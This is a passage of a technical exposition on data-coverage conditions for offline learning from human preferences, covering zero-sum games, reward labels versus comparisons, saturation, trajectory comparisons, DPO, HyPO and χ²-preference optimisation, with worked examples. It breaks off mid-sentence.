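Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out what a log must contain for a learner to find such an equilibrium. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the log records the actual payoffs. A log that covers the equilibrium is not always enough to find it. In their counterexample, the first player picks a row and wants a high payoff, and the second picks a column and wants a low one.

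| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The log has unlimited data on every combination except $(a_2,b_1)$. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. If it is 1, the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. The log contains both combinations, but a learner cannot tell which is the equilibrium. Whatever strategies it returns, the players' possible gains from switching add up to 0.25 or more in at least one of the two games.

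To confirm that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, the learner needs data on what happens when either player deviates. Cui and Du's *unilateral concentration* condition therefore requires the log to cover $(\mu^*,\nu)$ for every strategy $\nu$ and $(\mu,\nu^*)$ for every strategy $\mu$, where $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is the equilibrium. They prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough for all games, and they give a pessimistic algorithm that works under this one. For a game with one round and one context, the algorithm's error is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*AB/n}$, up to logarithms, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions and $C^*$ is the largest density ratio over these one-sided deviations.

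A preference is a game of this kind, where the payoff is the probability that one answer beats the other. Each label is a noisy measurement of a payoff, so frequencies are again a sensible measure of coverage, but we have to count pairs of answers. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and one beats all the others. Unilateral coverage requires comparisons of that answer with each of the other 999. Under Bradley–Terry, a single chain of comparisons linking it to the reference would be enough to learn how much higher its utility is than the reference's.

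A chain of comparisons between two responses does not determine which is preferred unless preferences follow a utility. Suppose unlimited labels show that A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, but nobody has compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so A beats C 80% of the time. With general preferences, A might beat C two-thirds of the time, in which case always giving A is best, or C might beat A two-thirds of the time, which makes the preferences cyclic. In each case, some policy wins at least half its matches against every opponent. But no single policy can guarantee winning more than 4/9 of its matches against every opponent in both cases. Giving A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise achieves 4/9.

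#### Coverage of every opponent

The offline guarantee of Ye and colleagues applies the same idea to classes of preference functions such as neural networks. Like FREEHAND, their algorithm plans for the worst candidate close to the maximum-likelihood fit $\hat P$, except that the candidates are preference functions and the worst case also includes the opponent. If the class $\mathcal P$ is finite and contains the true preference function, the loss is at most

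$$4\beta\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}},\qquad C(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi'}\,\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\big(\mathbb E[P(x,\pi^*,\pi')-\hat P(x,\pi^*,\pi')]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[(P(x,a,b)-\hat P(x,a,b))^2\big]},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\beta^2 = 2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$, $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium policy and $P(x,\pi^*,\pi')$ is its predicted win rate against $\pi'$.

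The ratio closely resembles the square of $C_r$. It divides the error in the quantity that matters by the error on logged pairs. The opponent $\pi'$ takes the place of the reference, but the learner can't choose the opponent. The coefficient is a maximum over all opponents, so a single opponent that the log covers badly is enough to make the coefficient large. If developers only wanted to beat one fixed policy, such as their current model, they wouldn't need the maximum over opponents, and covering a good policy against that fixed policy would be enough.

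The bound is also loose at realistic sizes. With a million candidate preference functions, $\delta=0.05$, a coefficient of 4 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 0.46, while the loss without the penalty for departing from the anchor can't exceed 0.5 because the best policy's guaranteed win rate is one half.

A refinement in the paper's appendix lets the bound use any opponent $\pi'$ instead of the worst-covered one, but adds a term for how much weaker $\pi'$ is than the strongest opponent under the pessimistic estimates. This helps if a well-covered opponent is nearly as strong as the strongest one under those estimates, but not if the class of preference functions allows an uncovered opponent to win every time. In Cui and Du's game with a missing payoff of 1, the pessimistic estimate of that payoff is 0 if payoffs can't be negative, so using the covered column $b_2$ in place of $b_1$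 adds 0.75 to the bound. The refinement therefore doesn't contradict their result that some games require full unilateral coverage.

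## How this differs from data with observed rewards

Comparison data needs to cover the comparator only relative to a reference, but it is misleading to say that reward-labelled data must cover it in absolute terms, because choosing an action never requires absolute utilities. Whatever kind of data the log contains, adding a constant to every answer's utility does not change which answer is best. The two kinds of data differ in which utility differences they can supply.

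Numerical scores put every logged action on one scale, so they identify the gap between any two actions that appear in the log. In the earlier log with equal numbers of A–B, B–C and D–E comparisons, the labels identify only four of the ten gaps among the five answers. If labellers had scored each answer instead, the log would identify all ten.

The advantage holds only if the scores share a scale. Suppose one labeller scored A, B and C, and a harsher one scored D and E. The unknown difference in harshness would act like the missing constant, and we again couldn't tell from the log whether A is better than D.

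### What the constant costs

With linear utility, we can compute the coverage coefficient for both kinds of data. Suppose there is one context and the features are $\phi(a) = (1, z)$, where $z$ now contains every feature of the action except the constant, so the utility is $\theta_0 + w\cdot z$. Let $\bar z$ and $V$ be the mean and covariance of $z$ over logged actions, and let $z_\pi$ be its mean under the comparator.

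With reward labels, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over logged actions takes the place of the difference covariance. It is easiest to invert if we first rewrite the utility as

$$\theta_0 + w\cdot z = (\theta_0 + w\cdot\bar z) + w\cdot(z-\bar z).$$

This redefines the constant but leaves every prediction unchanged. In the new features, $(1, z-\bar z)$, the matrix has a 1 in the first position, $V$ in the other block and zeros elsewhere. The squared coefficient for the comparator's value is therefore

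$$C_{\text{rew}}^2 = 1 + (z_\pi-\bar z)^\top V^{-1}(z_\pi-\bar z) = 1 + M^2.$$

Here $M$ is the *Mahalanobis distance* between the comparator's mean and the data's. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations between them.

For comparisons, suppose the log draws the two actions in each pair independently from the same distribution. The constant cancels, and the difference in $z$ has covariance $2V$. With the logged distribution as the reference policy, this gives

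$$C_{\text{lin}}^2 = (z_\pi-\bar z)^\top (2V)^{-1}(z_\pi-\bar z) = \frac{M^2}{2}.$$

Suppose $z$ is the length of an answer, the logged answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the comparator's answers average 300. Then $M = 2$, and the squared coefficients are 5 and 2.

| Data | Quantity to estimate | Squared coefficient | At $M=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward labels | comparator's value | $1+M^2$ | 5 |
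| Reward labels | comparator's lead over the logged average | $M^2$ | 4 |
| Independent pairs | comparator's lead over the logged average | $M^2/2$ | 2 |

The extra 1 in the first row comes from the constant. A learner with reward labels can remove it by subtracting the logged average too, as the second row shows. Zhu and colleagues note that most work on offline learning assumes a bounded coefficient without subtraction. That assumption is convenient when the data are scores, but choosing an action does not require it.

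These coefficients can't be compared as sample sizes, because scores and comparisons have different noise. If scores have noise with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the comparator's estimated lead is $4s^2/n$. A comparison of evenly matched answers is as informative as a measurement of their gap with noise variance 4, so for such pairs the variance is $2\times4/n = 8/n$. Matching the precision of $n$ of these comparisons therefore takes $n/2$ scores at $s=1$ and $2n$ scores at $s=2$.

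Using only differences within pairs also loses information, despite the smaller coefficient for pairs. Suppose labellers scored both answers in each of $n$ pairs. The lead estimated from all $2n$ scores has variance $2s^2/n$. If the developers kept only the difference within each pair, the variance would double to $4s^2/n$, because they would discard the variation from one pair to the next, which contains half the information about $w$. The loss can be much greater when the pairs belong to different contexts.

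### Variation between contexts

The features of logged answers vary within each context and also from one context to another. Let $W$ be the average covariance within a context, and $B$ the covariance of the contexts' averages. If a log has one constant for all contexts, reward labels can use the whole of $W+B$. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws for the same context, the difference covariance is

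$$\Sigma = 2W,$$

so the comparisons lose $B$ entirely.

Suppose a log has two prompts, one asking for an essay and the other for a fact. The logged essays all have 1,000 words, and their average score is 6. The logged factual answers all have 200 words, and their average score is 2. If utility is $\theta_0 + wz$, where $z$ is the length in hundreds of words, then $w = (6 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 0.5$. Comparisons between logged answers to the same prompt could not identify $w$, because both answers always have the same length. But $w$ matters for the choice of policy, because a model could give a longer answer to the factual question.

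The reward labels are informative here only because we assume that both prompts share one constant. Labellers might dislike length, with $w=-0.1$, but give essays 4.8 more points for other reasons. The average scores would still be 4 points apart. A learner that relied on them would expand the factual answer to 1,000 words, expecting to gain 4 points, but would lose 0.8. If the model had a separate constant for each prompt, as in economists' fixed-effects models, reward labels would not identify $w$ either. Comparisons within a prompt discard the variation between prompts, but this also keeps the learner from mistaking a difference between prompts for an effect of the answers.

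The loss is less extreme if lengths vary within each prompt. Suppose half the essays have 900 words and half have 1,100, while half the factual answers have 100 and half have 300. Then $W=1$ and $B=16$. The table gives the squared coefficient for a comparator that adds 200 words to every answer from the logged policy.

| Data | Variance in length that the learner can use | Squared coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
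| Reward labels, one constant for both prompts | 17 | 0.24 |
| Reward labels, a constant for each prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Pairs within a prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs drawn without regard to prompt, one constant for both | 34 | 0.12 |

Cross-prompt pairs restore the lost variation because their feature differences include the difference between the prompts' averages. They also require the assumption about a shared constant again. In this example, they lose most of their apparent advantage because essays have much higher utility than factual answers and so win nearly every comparison.

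### Saturation

If a labeller reports a utility with noise of fixed size, the report is equally informative whether the utility is 1 or 5. With comparisons, the amount of information depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two answers. Statisticians measure it by how sharply the log-likelihood curves. Under Bradley–Terry, the curvature is the same whichever answer wins:

$$-\frac{d^2}{d\Delta^2}\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\frac{d^2}{d\Delta^2}\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\,[1-\sigma(\Delta)].$$

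| Gap $\Delta$ | Better answer wins | Information $\sigma'(\Delta)$ | Comparisons needed for the precision of one even match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

The information falls because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, an effect called *saturation*. This makes the size of a large gap hard to estimate, but its direction is still easy to determine. At a gap of 4, the worse answer wins a majority of three comparisons only about once in a thousand times. Saturation is therefore harmless if the learner only has to pick the better of two answers that labellers compared directly. It is a problem when the learner needs a weight to predict other gaps, or has to compare a large gain on one prompt with small losses on others.

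In the essay example, suppose $w=0.5$. A 200-word difference within a prompt is then a utility gap of 1, while the cross-prompt gaps range from 3 to 5. If we multiply each squared difference in length by $\sigma'(\Delta)$ and average, a comparison within a prompt provides 0.39 units of information about $w$, and a pair drawn without regard to prompt provides 0.77. The second is about twice as informative, rather than the factor of 17 suggested by the variances in the earlier table, 2 and 34.

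The factors $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ in the earlier bounds account for the worst saturation over all permitted gaps. Bounds for reward labels have no such factors, so they can differ enormously from bounds for comparisons even when coverage is equally good.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces $\gamma$ with $\zeta$, the smallest slope over only the gaps that permitted weights could assign to the logged pairs. Suppose feature vectors can have length 3 and the weight vector has length at most 1. Gaps between arbitrary actions can then reach 6, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.0025. If no logged feature difference is longer than 2, the logged gaps cannot exceed 2, and $\zeta$ is at least 0.105. However, this bound requires stronger coverage. For linear utility, the logged differences must vary in every direction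 of feature space, which fails if any feature has the same value for both actions in every pair.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental this factor is. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give a bound with a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total utility. They describe exponential dependence on the range of utility as a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model and note that it appears throughout the theoretical literature. But the results they cite for this are mostly guarantees, and a large factor in a guarantee doesn't prove that every method needs that much data.

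Whether the factor can be avoided depends on which answers the log compares. Suppose two answers have a utility gap of 10. In 10,000 direct comparisons, the worse one would win less than once on average, so the labels would hardly help distinguish a gap of 10 from one of 12. Now suppose the log also contains nine intermediate answers, each one unit better than the last, and the 10,000 comparisons are split evenly across the ten steps. The standard error of the estimated gap is then about 0.23. However, a learner with a fixed log cannot add these intermediate comparisons if they are missing.

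### A log of nothing but the best action

Scores and comparisons differ most when the log contains only the optimal action $a^*$. Suppose the log has 10,000 rows for one prompt, each with a score whose standard deviation is 1. The average score is typically within 0.01 of the true utility of $a^*$. That is enough to decide, for example, whether to send the answer or pass the question to a person, if the utility of passing it on is known.

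In a comparison log, each row would compare $a^*$ with itself. Every feature difference would be zero, so $\Sigma$ would be the zero matrix. Each label would be a fair coin toss whatever the utilities are, so collecting more rows would not help.

Both learners can still choose $a^*$. With scores, a pessimistic learner has a tight lower bound on the utility of $a^*$, but its lower bound for any other action is only the lowest utility the model permits. With comparisons, the learner can use the logged policy as its reference. Then $C_r$ is 0, and the guarantee of doing at least as well as the data still holds. As with an empty log, a learner with an unrestricted class of utility functions returns the reference, which here is $a^*$.

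The labels contribute nothing to this guarantee, because the learner just imitates the logged answers. It would do the same if the log contained only a terrible answer. With scores, developers could see that the answer's utility was low. The comparison learner also needs the right reference. If the reference is another action, $b$, the coefficient for $a^*$ is infinite.

The formulas from the one-context model still give sensible values near this extreme. Suppose 99% of logged actions are $a^*$ and 1% are $b$, and let $z$ be 1 for $a^*$ and 0 for $b$. Then $M^2$ is about 0.01, so the squared coefficient is 1.01 for reward labels and 0.005 for independent pairs. The second value is small only because the comparator is very close to the reference. Only about 2% of the pairs compare $a^*$ with $b$.

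A learner can learn even more from scores when such a log covers many prompts. The best answers to different prompts have different features, so a learner with reward labels and one constant shared across prompts may be able to estimate the weights and then predict the utilities of unlogged answers. Comparing each best answer with itself still gives no information about any weight.

### Whole sequences of actions

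In tasks with several steps, the log contains whole sequences of actions, called *trajectories*. People may compare two trajectories without judging the individual steps. Zhan and colleagues show that learning from such comparisons can be much harder than learning from a reward label at every step.

Coverage can be measured with either of two density ratios. *Per-step coverage* is the largest ratio of how often the comparator takes an action in a situation at a given step to how often the log does. *Per-trajectory coverage* is the same ratio for complete trajectories. If the per-step ratio is $C$, the per-trajectory ratio can be as large as $C^H$ in a task with $H$ steps. For example, suppose the log chooses between two actions by a coin toss at each of 10 steps, and the comparator always takes the first. The ratio is 2 at each step but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for the trajectory, because the log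 makes all 10 of the comparator's choices with probability 1/1,024.

When rewards are observed at every step, the usual requirement is per-step coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when the data compares trajectories, even if a trajectory's utility is the sum of its steps' utilities. For any $C$ above 1 and any task length of at least two, there are problems with per-step coverage of at most $C$ where the expected loss is at least a constant times $\min(C-1, 1)$, however many comparisons are logged.

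A two-step example shows how this can happen. At each step, the choice is between $a$ and $b$. In one possible world, $a$ has utility 1 and $b$ has utility 0 at both steps. In the other, the utilities are reversed. Suppose half the logged trajectories are $ab$ and half are $ba$. Each action makes up half the log at each step, so per-step coverage is 2. But both trajectories have total utility 1 in both worlds, so the two sides of every comparison are equally likely to be preferred. The best policy is $aa$ in one world and $bb$ in the other, and no learner can tell from this data which world it is in. Any policy it chooses has total utility at least 1 below the best policy's in one of the worlds.

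Numerical scores for whole trajectories would fail in the same way, because every total would be 1. A single trajectory with a score for each step would be enough to identify which world is real. In this example, the difficulty comes from combining the steps into one label, not from comparing trajectories.

#### When per-step coverage is enough

Two later papers show that the difficulty largely disappears if the log was produced by a *Markov* policy, which chooses each action from the current situation alone. Such a policy could not have produced the log in the example, where the second action was always the opposite of the first. If a Markov policy chose $a$ or $b$ with equal probability at both steps, the log would also contain $aa$ and $bb$. One pair in eight would compare these two, and those comparisons would reveal the world.

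Jia and colleagues generalise this reasoning. They show that, under a Markov policy, there is a limit to how far a candidate utility function's errors on earlier steps can cancel its errors on later ones. Once we know the situation between them, the earlier and later parts of a trajectory are independent, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the two parts. If the earlier errors varied much, the later ones could not reliably cancel them, and the predicted totals would be wrong too. From this they prove that the candidate's mean squared error on the totals of a policy's trajectories is at most of order $H^3C$ times its error on the log, up to logarithms, where $C$ is the per-step ratio. They extend the result to comparisons, with the saturation factor described above.

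Their guarantee for the policy that maximises the fitted utility requires the log to cover both the learned policy and the optimal one. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use pessimism to remove the need to cover the learned policy when the data are comparisons. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step utilities to the trajectory labels, computes a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value that is consistent with the data, and shifts probability towards actions that do well under that estimate. Its guarantee depends only on per-step coverage of the optimal policy, provided that a trajectory's utility is the sum of its step utilities and that both trajectories in each pair are independent draws from one Markov policy.

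These results are compatible with the lower bound from Zhan and colleagues, which allows any distribution over trajectories in the log and lets the two trajectories in a pair have different distributions. The one-context formula shows how much the extra assumptions can help. In the ten-step task with coin tosses, additive utility is linear in ten features, one for each step. Each feature has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4 in the log, while the comparator's value is 1, so each contributes 1 to $M^2$. The squared coefficient for comparisons is therefore $10/2 = 5$. If utility could be any function of the whole trajectory, the squared coefficient would be 511.5.

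Ren and Xie also show that with one numerical score per trajectory, the number of trajectories required grows like $H^4$, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When a reward is observed at every step, the corresponding lower bound grows like $H^3$. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$ as the one for trajectory scores, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model. Those constants probably include a saturation factor, $\kappa$, that is very large in long tasks. If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, two ten-step trajectories can differ in utility by 10, which makes $\kappa$ about 22,000.

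Zhan and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having people compare single actions. A labeller would judge each action by the total utility it leads to if every later action is optimal. The relevant range is then how much one action can change total utility, which can be far smaller than the range of total utility itself. If the smaller range is 1, the corresponding factor is about 5. However, this is hard for labellers, because they must know how the rest of the task would go with optimal actions.

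#### Limits of the per-step results

The improvement also depends on the total utility being a sum over steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the total is a product. They prove that achieving an expected loss below 1/8 can require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with numerical outcome labels and a per-step ratio of at most 2. For $H=30$, their bound gives more than 268 million trajectories. Most failed trajectories look the same, since a failure does not show which step went wrong.

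The Markov assumption alone does little for language models. A model writes an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the situation at each step includes all the tokens so far. Jia and colleagues point out that per-step coverage then essentially reduces to per-trajectory coverage. If the situation at the last step of the ten-step example included the nine earlier choices, only one logged trajectory in 512 would reach the comparator's situation at that step. Only half of those would take its final action, so the per-step ratio would itself be 1,024. Language models therefore also need features that link different answers.

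## Coverage when training is anchored to a fixed policy

Developers rarely train language models with the pessimistic algorithms described so far. Their usual safeguard against overrated answers is an anchor policy. They maximise

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anc}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anc}}) = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

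with a learned utility in place of $r$. Here $\pi_{\text{anc}}$ is the anchor, which most papers write as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, earlier called $\tau$.

### From the anchored objective to DPO

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the anchor's probabilities by a factor that grows with utility:

$$\pi^*_\beta(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

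Taking logarithms and solving for utility gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If we put this expression into the objective, it becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$, so $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy. Any other policy $\pi$ has an objective value that is lower by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$.

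In the South African example, suppose the anchor gives the two answers equal probability. Their utilities are 1.5 and 0, so the best policy names Ramaphosa 82% of the time at $\beta=1$, 95% at $\beta=0.5$ and almost always at $\beta=0.1$.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the expression for utility in reverse. It treats every policy $\pi$ as a hypothesis about utility, namely that $r(x,a)$ equals $\beta\log[\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)]$ plus a term in $x$ alone. That term cancels in every comparison of two answers to one prompt, so the hypothesis predicts

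$$P(a \text{ beats } b\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(b\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO fits the policy to the logged comparisons by maximum likelihood. The language model itself defines an *implicit utility*, so developers need neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the model during training. This is practical because $Z(x)$ cancels, and computing it would require a sum over every possible answer.

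### A penalty that ignores the amount of data

The anchor seems to have some of the same effect as pessimism. If it generated the logged answers, answers that are rare under the anchor are also rare in the log, and the penalty for moving away from the anchor discourages a policy from favoring them. Unlike a pessimistic penalty, however, this penalty does not shrink as labels accumulate.

Suppose the anchor gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%. A log of 1,000 pairs drawn independently from the anchor has about two comparisons between these answers. If the answers are equally good, the rare one wins both comparisons a quarter of the time, and the fitted gap is then as large as the learner allows, say 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the rare answer under the trained policy become $(0.001/0.999)\times e^{20}$, or nearly 490,000 to 1, so two labels are enough to make the policy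 give the rare answer almost every time.

A larger $\beta$ prevents this. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy gives the rare answer only about 5% of the time. But the rate would be the same if a million pairs, about 2,000 of them comparing the two answers, had shown that the gap of 2 was real.

The penalty also grows slowly as an answer becomes rarer under the anchor. It is $6.9\beta$ for always giving an answer with anchor probability 1/1,000 and $13.8\beta$ for always giving one with probability one in a million. The penalty doubles, while the standard error of the answer's estimated lead grows about 32-fold.

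### Global and partial coverage

DPO has a further weakness because its loss involves only the logged answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with two-stage methods, which fit a reward model to the log and then maximise $J_\beta$ using answers sampled from the current policy. Nobody labels these samples, so DPO and the two-stage methods use the same comparisons.

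Their counterexample has one prompt and three answers, and the anchor assigns probability 0 to the third. For illustration, let the first two have utilities 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best policy for $J_\beta$ | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.661 | 0.243 | 0.095 |

The third row comes from multiplying the best policy's first two probabilities by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$ and giving the remaining probability to $y_3$. With the correct $Z$, this policy's implicit utility is 0.1 too low for both logged answers, so the mean squared error is only 0.01. The implicit gap between them is exactly right, so no number of labels can make DPO rank the second row above the third. But the third row gives positive probability to $y_3$, which has zero probability under the anchor, so its divergence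 from the anchor is infinite and $J_\beta = -\infty$.

The constant is missing here too, because the comparisons determine the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s but not their sum. DPO's loss would be the same if $y_3$ had 90% of the probability. Song and colleagues chose a policy with a small error to show that even accurate learning on the logged answers isn't enough. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one.

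A neural network gives every answer a positive probability, so in practice the loss would be finite. If $y_3$ had anchor probability $10^{-10}$ and utility 0, the policy in the last row would still fall short of the best one by about 1.9, nearly twice the utility gap between the logged answers.

#### What the log must cover

Suppose the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for a fitted utility $\hat r$, whether explicit or implicit, and write $e = r^*-\hat r$. Song and colleagues show that

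$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*_\beta,\;b\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(x,a) - e(x,b)\big].$$

The right side resembles the numerator of $C_r$, with the learned policy in place of the reference. Without pessimism, the comparison data has to cover the difference between the best policy and whichever policy training produces.

*Global coverage* guarantees this by requiring $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)\le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and every answer. If the anchor generated the log and the fitted gaps have mean squared error $\epsilon^2$, DPO's loss is then at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\,\epsilon$. The paper calls this condition both necessary and sufficient, since the counterexample applies when it fails. Language models cannot meet it in any useful sense, because the anchor's probabilities sum to one and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is therefore at least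 the number of possible answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens.

Two-stage methods need only *partial coverage*. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximises the penalised score diverges from the anchor by at most $2R'/\beta$. The density ratio therefore needs to be bounded only for policies within that limit. The loss, again measured by $J_\beta$, has the same form as before, but with this smaller ratio.

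Partial coverage still requires much more than covering one comparator policy. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence can be as large as 20, which allows a policy that always gives an answer to which the anchor assigns probability $e^{-20}$, about one in 485 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone is not enough for these methods, because a limit on the divergence allows such large probability ratios.

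The separation also depends on bounded scores, because a reward model that could give $y_3$ an unlimited score would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers commonly clip or normalise scores, so the assumption is reasonable, but it means the advantage comes from the limit on divergence. Song and colleagues confirm this by proving that DPO has the same guarantee as two-stage methods if it is restricted to policies within the same distance of the anchor.

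#### Adding the penalty back

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is a practical method based on this. It adds to DPO's loss a divergence penalty estimated on unlabelled samples from the current model. The experiments used TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Divergence from the anchor |
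| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO trains directly for low divergence, so its higher win rates are better evidence than its lower divergence that DPO was drifting in harmful directions. In a second test, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the original model's average score was 8.10, compared with 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

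HyPO still had a lower win rate on TL;DR than earlier work reported for proximal policy optimisation, a two-stage method. Controlling the divergence therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage of two-stage training. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better to answers that aren't in the logged data.

#### When an unlogged answer should gain probability

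DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a logged pair, so unlogged answers gain probability. Whether this is good depends on the features that connect the logged and unlogged answers. Song and colleagues illustrate the good case with three answers whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The anchor is uniform, and the log compares only the first two answers. Let the true weights be $(1,10)$, so that the utilities are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as $(10,1)$, which would make a logged answer the best.) The feature difference between the third and second answers is the same as that between the second and first, so the logged comparisons are enough to determine how much better the third is than the second. At $\beta=1$ the best policy gives the third answer 99% of the probability, so both logged answers should lose probability.

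In a simulation without features, the researchers used 500 answers and a log that covered half of them. DPO again moved probability to the unlogged half, but this time without any information about which of those answers were good.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty that does track uncertainty. They measure departure from the anchor with the average density ratio,

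$$C^\pi = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

which equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, as they define it. For a policy that always gives an answer with anchor probability $p$, it is $1/p$, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only $\log(1/p)$.

The reason this penalty works is easiest to see for a learner with an explicit fitted utility. Suppose the anchor generated both answers in each pair independently, and the fitted gaps have root-mean-square error $\epsilon$. The error in the estimated lead of $\pi$ over the anchor is then

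$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\text{anc}}}\big[e(x,a)-e(x,b)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\epsilon \;\le\; \beta C^\pi + \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds for any positive $\beta$ because a square cannot be negative. The estimated lead minus $\beta C^\pi$ is therefore a lower bound on the true lead, up to a constant that is the same for all policies. A learner that maximises this difference is pessimistic, and its anchor is also the reference policy whose value is subtracted to compute the lead.

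By the usual argument for pessimism, the loss relative to any comparator is at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}}\,\epsilon + \beta C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

and setting $\beta = \epsilon/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}})$ reduces this to $2\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}}\,\epsilon$. Only the comparator's coverage appears.

#### A one-line change to DPO

To avoid training a reward model, Huang and colleagues combine the χ² penalty with the Kullback–Leibler one. The best policy for the combined objective satisfies

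$$r(x,a) = \beta\,\varphi\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)}\right) + \text{a term in } x \text{ alone}, \qquad \varphi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The last term cancels in comparisons, as in DPO. The resulting method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), is DPO with $\varphi$ in place of the logarithm and a limit on the size of the implicit gaps. The Kullback–Leibler part is needed because the χ² penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the identity fails.

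In the earlier example, two lucky labels gave a rare answer a fitted gap of 2. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's policy gives that answer almost all the probability, but χPO's gives it only 1.8%, because $\varphi$ grows in proportion to the density ratio once the ratio is large. If the gap were real, the learner would need a $\beta$ of about 0.002 to give the answer 90% probability. The theory allows $\beta$ to fall like $1/\sqrt n$, so a learner with more data can move further from the anchor.

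The main theorem concerns expected utility itself, without any penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, it states that

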